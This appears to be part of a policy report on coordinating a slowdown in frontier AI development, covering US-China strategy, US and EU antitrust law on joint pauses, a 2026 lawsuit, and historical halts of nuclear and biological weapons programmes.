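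China might have more to gain from a mutual slowdown than the United States. If Parrack is right that compute increasingly turns into research speed, a country with a ninth of America's compute should expect to fall further behind in an open race. An equal cap on training runs would make that disadvantage matter less. But Beijing would want to know that the cap also bound the Americans, and the American government has been trying to slow Chinese companies for years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this aggressive approach could disrupt progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The stricter export controls in Amodei's plan would lengthen the democracies' lead and give them more time to slow down, but would also make an American offer to slow down together look more like containment.

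In September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. The summit and the Qiushi essay make it less safe to assume that China would refuse to cooperate, though they do not overturn Garekar's judgement.

### How Beijing might see an American state project

Chinese state media treated the September proposals as a plot, even though they came from private companies and the American president had rejected them. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that Washington could hold those companies to a promise, or suspect that the companies wanted to protect their position before selling shares. A state project would remove some of these doubts.

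A project run with the Pentagon would also look like a weapons programme to Beijing. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, they would have more reason to race, or even to attack first. Forethought's best guess is also that centralizing would intensify the race between the two countries. In the illustration above, anything that made the United States look more certain to race would push p, as seen from China, further below 80 percent.

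The effect of a government takeover on the chances of a pause would depend largely on when and why it happened. If Washington nationalized the laboratories to win the race and then asked China to slow down, Beijing would probably suspect a trick. If the two governments had already agreed on limits and Washington took over the laboratories to enforce them, the takeover could make the American promise easier to believe. Under most current proposals for a national project, the government would take over the laboratories before negotiating.

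## Whether antitrust law forbids companies to slow down together

American companies could agree to slow down without waiting for China or a government takeover. But American antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors to supply less as a conspiracy against customers, with no clear exception for products that might be dangerous. Companies that agreed to a pause could therefore end up in court, as four already have.

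### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Because a literal reading would ban most business contracts, the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute violations, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can also bring civil cases. A customer who wins collects three times the loss.

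A plaintiff first has to show an agreement, but the companies need not have signed anything or even spoken to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for later showings of their films. The letter listed all eight as recipients, and each had a reason to go along only if the others did. They largely complied, and the Court inferred a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the request with one another.

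Companies may still watch a rival and copy it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, mainly because none had entered another's. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company might have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons. By the same logic, an AI company that pauses after seeing a rival pause has not broken the law, even if both hoped this would happen.

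The plaintiff must also show that the agreement was unreasonable. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less restraint. But under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering any justification.

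Suppose five AI companies each release two major models a year, and they agree to release only one each. Customers keep paying the same subscription for older models, and no company has to worry about losing them to a better one. That looks very much like a limit on output. An agreement to halt training is a little harder to classify, because the companies would be withholding a product they haven't yet made. Courts sometimes avoid the per se rule for types of arrangements they have little experience with, and no court seems to have ruled on a safety pause in AI.

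### Four ways to pause

Felstead (2025), a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these rules to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* finds that companies face more legal risk the more strongly they commit to one another, except when a law requires the pause.

Companies that each decide separately to pause run little antitrust risk because they have made no agreement. But a separate pause can easily turn into an agreement. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and the resulting agreement might be illegal.

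Publicly discussing a pause can also be risky. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive told investors on a conference call how it would price if its main rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge even if nobody accepts. Valassis settled, so no court tested the theory. In June Anthropic similarly said that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same, although its statement was about safety, not prices.

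A shared outside auditor is easier to defend than a direct pact between companies. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each sign a contract with the same auditor. If the auditor finds that an Anthropic model could help someone build a weapon, OpenAI's contract requires it to stop work on similar models. OpenAI has promised Anthropic nothing, but Anthropic's failed test still restricts OpenAI's output. Felstead thinks the companies could plausibly argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion.

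Signing separate contracts with an AI auditor would not necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. Apple signed separate agreements with five large publishers before it began selling e-books in 2010, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that it had organised a conspiracy among them to raise prices. The auditor would have a much better motive than Apple did, but its contracts, like Apple's, would make sense to each company mainly because the others had signed too.

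A formal pact among the companies carries the greatest antitrust risk. They would be agreeing to curtail research and supply, and a court could hold this illegal under the per se rule without considering their reasons.

If a statute requires the pause, the companies can obey it together without violating the Sherman Act. They can also campaign for such a statute together. Since a 1961 case about railroads that lobbied against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition.

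With both the auditor and the pact, whatever makes a pause believable also helps to prove an agreement. To deter cheating, the companies need to write down what triggers the pause, who inspects, what each company must report and the penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could show all of this to a jury. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this "the real quagmire". A vague, unwritten understanding would be harder to prove, but it would also do much less to reassure anyone.

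Monitoring can also create an antitrust problem if competitors learn too much about each other's plans. An evaluator who told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to release its next model would be passing on the kind of information that helps companies collude. The evaluator could avoid this by telling the other companies only whether Anthropic had kept to the agreed limits, or by reporting to a regulator instead.

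### Whether safety is a defence

In the 1970s, the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to bid against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement to limit competition by claiming that competition in its field was too dangerous.

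AI companies would be making an uncomfortably similar claim, that competition pushes them to cut corners. They could point out that the engineers banned competitive bids on every project, dangerous or not, while a pause could be limited to models that had failed a test. They could also argue that a pause improves the product, because customers want safe models but cannot check safety themselves. But that argument leaves out most of the benefit. The people a pause would save from an engineered virus may not be customers of any AI company, and under *Professional Engineers*, courts have little room to count benefits unrelated to competition.

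*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) offers a possible way around the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association limited how many football games its members could televise and how often each team could appear. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia objected. The Supreme Court said courts would ordinarily condemn such limits per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a football league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. The association still lost, because it didn't need to limit broadcasts to have a league.

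An AI company might argue that safe AGI, like a football league, is impossible unless competitors accept some common restraint. This could be true, but it would be difficult to prove while the companies were selling frontier models without such a restraint. Even if a judge accepted the argument, the companies would only be entitled to a trial under the rule of reason, where they would still face the ruling in *Professional Engineers* that a restraint can't be defended on the ground that competition itself is unsafe.

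The case with the most similar facts never reached a judgment. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The companies had presented their arrangement as a joint effort against smog, in which they shared patents. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others were ready. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier.

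The carmakers settled that October through a consent decree, a court order both sides agree to. They admitted nothing, but promised to license the shared patents without royalties and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. The decree doesn't bind other courts because it was a settlement, but it shows that the government has treated an agreement to slow down a technology as an antitrust offence, even before the technology is on sale.

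The carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that would have made their products safer, whereas AI companies would be delaying the products that might cause harm. A judge might well care about this difference. But the carmakers also described their cooperation as a public service, and the government took more than a decade to challenge it.

### The lawful routes

Companies have several ways to reduce the risk or remove it, and they protect against different plaintiffs.

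| Route | Who could still sue | Could it cover a halt in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | States, customers, and the agencies if they changed their minds | If the agencies said so |
| Business review letter | States, customers, and the Justice Department if it changed its mind | Possibly, for one specific plan |
| Cooperative research statute | Anyone, but customers might recover only their actual losses | Probably not |
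| Defense Production Act agreement | Few people, if the companies kept to the agreement | Possibly, if the president wanted it |
| Statutory exemption | Whoever Congress still allowed to | If Congress wrote it that way |
| Legal mandate | Nobody, for obeying it | Yes |

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would presume lawful. A research collaboration usually qualified if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. Two of five frontier developers could have worked together, since three competitors would have remained outside, but a pause by two would hardly slow frontier development. A pause by all five would not have qualified, because no competitors would have remained. New guidelines would therefore need a separate provision for safety.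 For example, the agencies could say that they will judge a pause after a failed test under the rule of reason.

A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. A favourable letter would reassure a company's board, though private plaintiffs and the states could still sue. Reviews often take months, but early in the Covid pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

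Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research that companies carry out under a contract. If the companies notify the agencies, customers who sue can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was holding back American technology. The act suits joint safety testing but not a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products and mostly excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the joint venture. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Congress could amend the act to cover pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders can review.

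The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government bring competitors into a voluntary agreement for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement can use it as a defence in antitrust cases, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in August 2020 so that companies could coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods. Governments have mostly used the act to increase supply, and a president who wanted to use it to slow AI development would have to explain how that served national defence. Companies also can't start the process themselves, so this protection would not be available under a president who opposed a slowdown.

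Congress could also write an exemption, as it did in 2015 when it let companies share information about cybersecurity threats and help one another respond without breaking antitrust law. Felstead's 2025 paper describes a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would do the same for "frontier model risk". The draft would protect a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous model, but it is less clear that it would protect the rivals if they then agreed to stop work. The 2015 law's own future is uncertain, because a long-term renewal faces objections to the cybersecurity agency at the Department of Homeland Security, ArcaMax reports.

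The simplest answer to the antitrust problem is a federal law requiring every developer to stop at a certain threshold, though getting Congress to pass it would be difficult. Under such a law, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, so they could stop together as lawfully as a single national project could. That would remove most of the national project's antitrust advantage.

### The dispute of 2026

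In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies breaking the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Around then, the department and the FTC were inviting comments on whether to replace the guidelines they had withdrawn. Several responses asked them to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories.

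On July 23, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), joined by Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The bill is mostly about foreign theft. Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026), presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage, while Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), also mentions other frontier risks to national security.

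Under the bill, companies could share information about threats and coordinate "defensive measures", according to a description from Capitol Releases. If sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the conduct, and price-fixing, market allocation and "similar core antitrust violations" would remain illegal, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Agreeing to limit output is one of the core violations. The bill would therefore help companies warn one another, but they would be unwise to rely on it to protect an agreement to pause.

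In his September essay, Amodei went further than this by asking for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety questions, including pace. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set policy. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let the incumbents stop competing with one another (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Yet he dissented in 2024 when the FTC withdrew its guidelines on collaboration, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

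Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had tried earlier that year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill. Congress had not enacted one when the first lawsuit came the next day.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They argue that a slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

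The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint includes no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports the sequence of statements they rely on. Amodei proposed coordination and said part of it would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that OpenAI had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

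*Interstate Circuit* gives this argument some support, since companies can form a conspiracy by accepting a common invitation. But the distributors in that case actually imposed the restrictions, whereas Altman promised only that progress would be slower than it could be, and the companies never announced a speed, a trigger or a penalty. Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' best evidence because it suggests private coordination, though it would help them less if those weeks went into designing safety tests. The plaintiffs also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good the models would have been otherwise. That loss is harder to show because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new frontier models in November.

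The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, so if the case gets far enough, a judge might have to decide whether a sincere fear of catastrophe matters under section 1. No judge appears to have ruled on that question by early December.

The administration has meanwhile hardened its position. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

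### For and against an exemption

The best reason for an exemption is that companies may otherwise avoid cooperation that is useful and lawful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. If that is right, the companies lost a chance to find problems before the public could use the models.

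An exemption would also let companies enforce a pact in court. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law. If five companies agreed that any company that broke the pact would pay the others $5 billion, a company that broke it could refuse to pay by arguing that the whole agreement was illegal. The penalties that Alaga and Schuett recommend might therefore be unenforceable without a change in the law, even if nobody outside the agreement ever sued.

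Opponents can point to companies that have used safety as a pretext for blocking competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic pipe, which was about to be approved in an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the scheme as lobbying protected from antitrust law. A leading AI company could likewise support a safety test that its own models passed and its competitors' models failed.

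Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but think safety talks can go ahead under the right structure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically mixed group of antitrust specialists whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Some doubted Congress could write a sensible exemption for a technology that changes so fast. One thought developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and preferred regulation. Another warned that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, companies would soon ask the agencies to accept other social goals too. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so their answers are weak evidence of what the profession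 thinks.

An exemption also wouldn't require any company to slow down, so Meta could still refuse. A mandate would be better if Congress is willing to pass one, because it would bind Meta too and wouldn't let the largest companies write the terms in private. If Congress won't go that far, a narrow exemption could still help, provided that it covered only pauses after a failed test, expired after a few months and required a government official to attend the companies' discussions.

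### How much is law and how much is fear

Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. This seems right for most of what they have done so far. Each company can slow its own research, let in evaluators, publish dangerous test results and campaign for a law. Altman was therefore probably right when he said that OpenAI could address safety without an exemption.

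Even a successful lawsuit might cost a company less than the slowdown itself. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and an illegal six-month slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. Each person loses $1 a month, for a total of $300 million, which a court would triple to $900 million. One company might have to pay all of it, because antitrust defendants generally cannot make one another contribute. If the chance of losing were 20 percent, the expected cost would be $180 million plus legal fees. In the earlier example, a company with a $4 billion monthly compute bill lost $6 billion in idle chips by halting training for three months. A company willing to bear that loss would probably not be deterred by the expected cost of a lawsuit.

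Those numbers exclude prison and the losses of business customers, which could be much larger. The Justice Department normally reserves criminal charges for secret cartels that fix prices, rig bids or divide markets, so it would be strange to prosecute executives who had publicly announced a safety pause. But Trump has boasted of his criminal and regulatory power over these companies.

His first administration showed how this could work. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the White House wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies the following month. It closed the case in February 2020 without taking action, but other carmakers had seen that they might be investigated too if they signed. The White House may be less aggressive towards AI companies in general. Baasch, its economic official,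 said in March that enforcers should be wary of intervening in the AI market, Bloomberg Law reported. But his reason was that the companies were competing hard, which would no longer be true if they agreed to stop.

Fear of litigation was a bigger obstacle to the modest steps of 2026 than the law was, and the companies' reluctance to fall behind was probably bigger than either. The law is a serious obstacle to a binding pact with inspectors and fines. Good lawyers might successfully defend the version with a shared auditor, but they could not guarantee it. A company would have to risk its business on a defence that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978, and might not be able to enforce the pact against a company that broke it.

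### The law in Europe

European Union law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had assured one another they would not compete to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their technical cooperation were acceptable, which is the kind of guidance AI companies would like from the American agencies.

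EU law presumes that some agreements are harmful "by object", but unlike the US per se rule, it can in principle exempt even these. The companies must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. A pause would be hard to justify under the first condition unless the Commission accepted safer progress as progress, and under the last if every leading developer joined. The EU's special rules for joint research help with shared testing, but generally don't protect agreements that limit output.

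European courts have sometimes been more willing than American courts to allow rules that serve a public purpose. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Dutch rule that banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. But in 2023 the court said that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

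Private lawsuits are a smaller risk in Europe, where customers can usually recover only their actual losses. But the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, even if the United States has exempted the pause from its own antitrust law. Companies that sell their models in both places would also need the Commission to accept the pause, or a European law that required it.

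## Whether governments stop their own dangerous programmes

A government that ran its own AGI project could stop it without permission from a court or a competition agency. People who favour private development doubt that it would want to. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, biological weapons and dangerous viruses, and some stopped.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany gave up

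The US Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, and in practice only the president could have ended it. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that an effort to build a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built a large industrial programme.

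The Allies took almost two years to find this out. Samuel Goudsmit led the scientists on a mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for evidence. In November 1944 he found documents in Strasbourg that showed Germany had no bomb and was far behind in reactor research. In his later account, which appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he notes that he found them eight months before the first American test.

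The work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos before Christmas 1944, and the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left for moral reasons. His superior asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Richard Feynman, who stayed, said many years later that it did not occur to him to reconsider his work when Germany was defeated.

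The people in charge of the Manhattan Project were never as focused on Germany as the scientists were. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In April 1945 Groves wrote to the secretary of war that Japan had always been the expected target. *“Always” the Target?* (Makhijani, 1995) argues that military planners were considering targets in the Pacific while the scientists thought they were racing Germany to build the bomb.

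Stopping would also have been embarrassing, because an official who shut the project down before it produced anything would have had to explain where the money went. The project had cost nearly $2 billion, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that it would face relentless investigation if it failed.

The war with Japan was still a serious reason to continue in 1944, so the decision is weak evidence that governments can't stop. What the United States did after Japan surrendered is stronger evidence, because it had no enemy left to defeat and no nuclear rival, but it kept building bombs and tested two in the Pacific in July 1946. It proposed international control of atomic energy that summer, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but according to the historian Houghton, the consensus in Washington had been that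 it would probably not have one before 1953. The United States therefore believed it had a lead of several years, far longer than any AI developer has today, and did not use it to pause.

American officials overestimated Germany and then underestimated the Soviet Union. The first mistake is more relevant to a slowdown because it shows that a government can keep racing a rival for two years after the rival has quit.

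### The nuclear test moratorium

From late 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all suspended nuclear weapons testing, although no treaty required them to. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a pause in AGI development, because rival governments stopped work they considered militarily valuable.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran nuclear tests and the president could halt them. Eisenhower had for years been interested in doing so. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot, according to documents from the National Security Archive. The other early aims of a test ban were to reduce radioactive fallout and limit Soviet progress, according to the Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*.

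But Eisenhower relied heavily on the AEC for advice about whether to stop the tests, and the AEC, which ran them, wanted to continue. He was reluctant to overrule it, and nothing happened for four years. In 1958 his science advisers, who had gained influence after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, gave him technical arguments for a ban. The head of a national AGI project would be in a similar position to the AEC, and a president who wanted a second opinion would need experts who did not work for the project.

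The Soviet Union announced a unilateral suspension of nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, and resumed that autumn. The United States and Britain stopped testing when treaty talks opened in Geneva at the end of October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped too. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice. France, which had not joined the suspension, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

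The moratorium covered little besides explosions. Laboratories kept designing weapons and factories kept making them, so the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,000 at the end of 1961. The meaning of "test" also left room for certain laboratory experiments. On August 7, 1961, President Kennedy approved raising the limit on these to one ton, presumably of explosive force, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. A pause on large training runs could leave similar gaps if developers kept buying chips and improving their algorithms.

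Both governments were under pressure to resume nuclear testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how people pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to end the moratorium. On August 8, 1961, the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to start testing again.

The Soviet Union resumed testing first, exploding a bomb in the atmosphere on September 1 and more than 50 others by early November, including one of about 50 megatons. A week after the first explosion, US intelligence agencies analysed its motives in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961). They thought Soviet generals wanted tests for several reasons, the most urgent probably being missile defence. Khrushchev also wanted to look tough in the dispute over Berlin. He had probably expected the Americans to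 resume first and take the blame. When they had not done so by late July, he apparently decided to go ahead, at a site his engineers had been preparing for many months.

Poor monitoring does not explain the collapse. Three American listening stations picked up the first explosion on the day it happened, according to a message in the nuclear archive of the human rights group ICAAD. Small underground tests were much harder to detect, and the intelligence agencies could not rule out that the Soviet Union had carried out some during the moratorium. But the tests that ended it were enormous, and Moscow had announced them. Monitoring can deter a government that wants to cheat while the others hold back, but it does little to deter one that would rather have everybody testing than nobody, as the Soviet leaders apparently did by the summer of 1961.

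After a personal appeal to Khrushchev failed, Kennedy ordered American tests to resume. The first was a small underground explosion on September 15, and Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes him as saying that the United States had been "forced reluctantly" into it. The Americans needed until April 1962 to restart atmospheric tests, so the Soviet Union's advance preparation gave it a head start of nearly eight months. The Office of the Historian's *October 1961* records that Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium" that month.

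The nuclear testing moratorium, though usually remembered as a failure, lasted 34 months, longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for AI safety. By that standard, a pause of the same length between the United States and China would be a success, as long as whichever side broke it first did no more damage than the Soviet Union did. That is a big condition, because an eight-month head start in recursive self-improvement might be decisive in a way that an eight-month head start in nuclear testing was not.

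In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. It lasted much longer than the moratorium, partly because they gave up much less. Their laboratories could still test new designs, and the Soviet Union did so until 1990 and the United States until 1992. Congress forced the US halt over President George H. W. Bush's opposition. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the US laboratories later received large budgets to replace explosions with computer simulations.

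### Biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union

The US Army had developed biological weapons since 1943, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. President Nixon took office in January 1969, ordered a review that spring, and renounced the weapons on November 25. The government would destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the ability to attack with biological weapons, but Nixon did not need their consent or a new law.

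The usual explanation for why Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme is that the weapons were not much use. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Nixon also had nuclear weapons, and told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them if anyone attacked the United States with germs.

But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* reports that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. It suggests that defence planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons, so Nixon wanted other governments to think they were not worth having. He was also under heavy criticism for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam. The weapons may therefore have been powerful but added little to the existing American arsenal.

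As far as anyone outside the government knows, the halt has largely held for more than 50 years. But in 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed under a presidential order five years earlier.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972. The convention banned the development and possession of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Around 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to secretly expand the military's existing programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

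Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was still developing biological weapons, but they could not prove it until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end. By then it had continued for two decades under a treaty that banned it. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that Nixon ended the American programme and assumed it was only better hidden than their own.

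The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes were both state-run, and both countries had nuclear weapons and signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The countries differed in how much their leaders valued biological weapons and in how easily outsiders could find out what the government was doing. Congress and the press made it risky for an American president to order a large secret violation, while a Soviet leader had no independent parliament or press to fear. A national AGI project in the United States would be easier to hold to a pause if Congress kept watching it, but the secrecy that many supporters of such a project want would make that oversight harder.

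### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is still the only country that has voluntarily dismantled nuclear weapons it developed itself, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023). The head of government controlled the programme directly, and only a few ministers knew about it. Armscor, the state-owned arms maker, built the bombs, and the Atomic Energy Corporation, also state-owned, enriched the uranium.

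The South African government never planned to use its nuclear bombs in battle. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, describes a strategy in three stages. The first stage, which South Africa never went past, was to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, the government would privately tell a power such as the United States, in the hope that the Americans would intervene. If that failed, it would announce the weapon or test one.

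South Africa's programme slowed twice before it ended. In August 1977 the superpowers discovered that the country was preparing an underground test site in the Kalahari desert. They put intense diplomatic pressure on the government, which abandoned the site, although work on bombs continued. In September 1985 the head of government confirmed a limit of seven bombs and allowed only minor, mostly theoretical research on advanced designs. Stumpf thinks this may have been the first sign of the later reversal.

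F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989, asked for a plan to dismantle the country's nuclear bombs and approved it in principle in November. The enrichment plant closed on February 1, 1990. Workers began taking the six finished bombs apart that July and had nearly finished by June 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in September.

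De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, explained that the threat that had led South Africa to build nuclear bombs was gone. The country had feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, but by the end of 1989, Angola had a ceasefire, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its 50,000 soldiers and the Cold War was ending. The bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations, and giving them up brought benefits such as an end to American nuclear sanctions.

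A less flattering explanation is that de Klerk's government may have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors. South African History Online's *24 March 1993* says the weapons had propped up the apartheid regime, and that the government dismantled them as apartheid was ending in negotiations with the liberation movements. If this was the motive, South Africa would be a poor model for AGI, since few governments expect to hand their laboratories over to their opponents. The government could easily have had both motives, and the available evidence does not show how much each contributed.

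At first, hardly anyone could check South Africa's work, because the whole operation was top secret. De Klerk appointed a retired physics professor to confirm that workers had accounted for every gram of nuclear material and destroyed the design information. According to South African History Online, the government initially hoped never to admit that the programme had existed. It disclosed the programme in March 1993, after foreign governments and journalists had alleged that it was hiding enriched uranium. In September, the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

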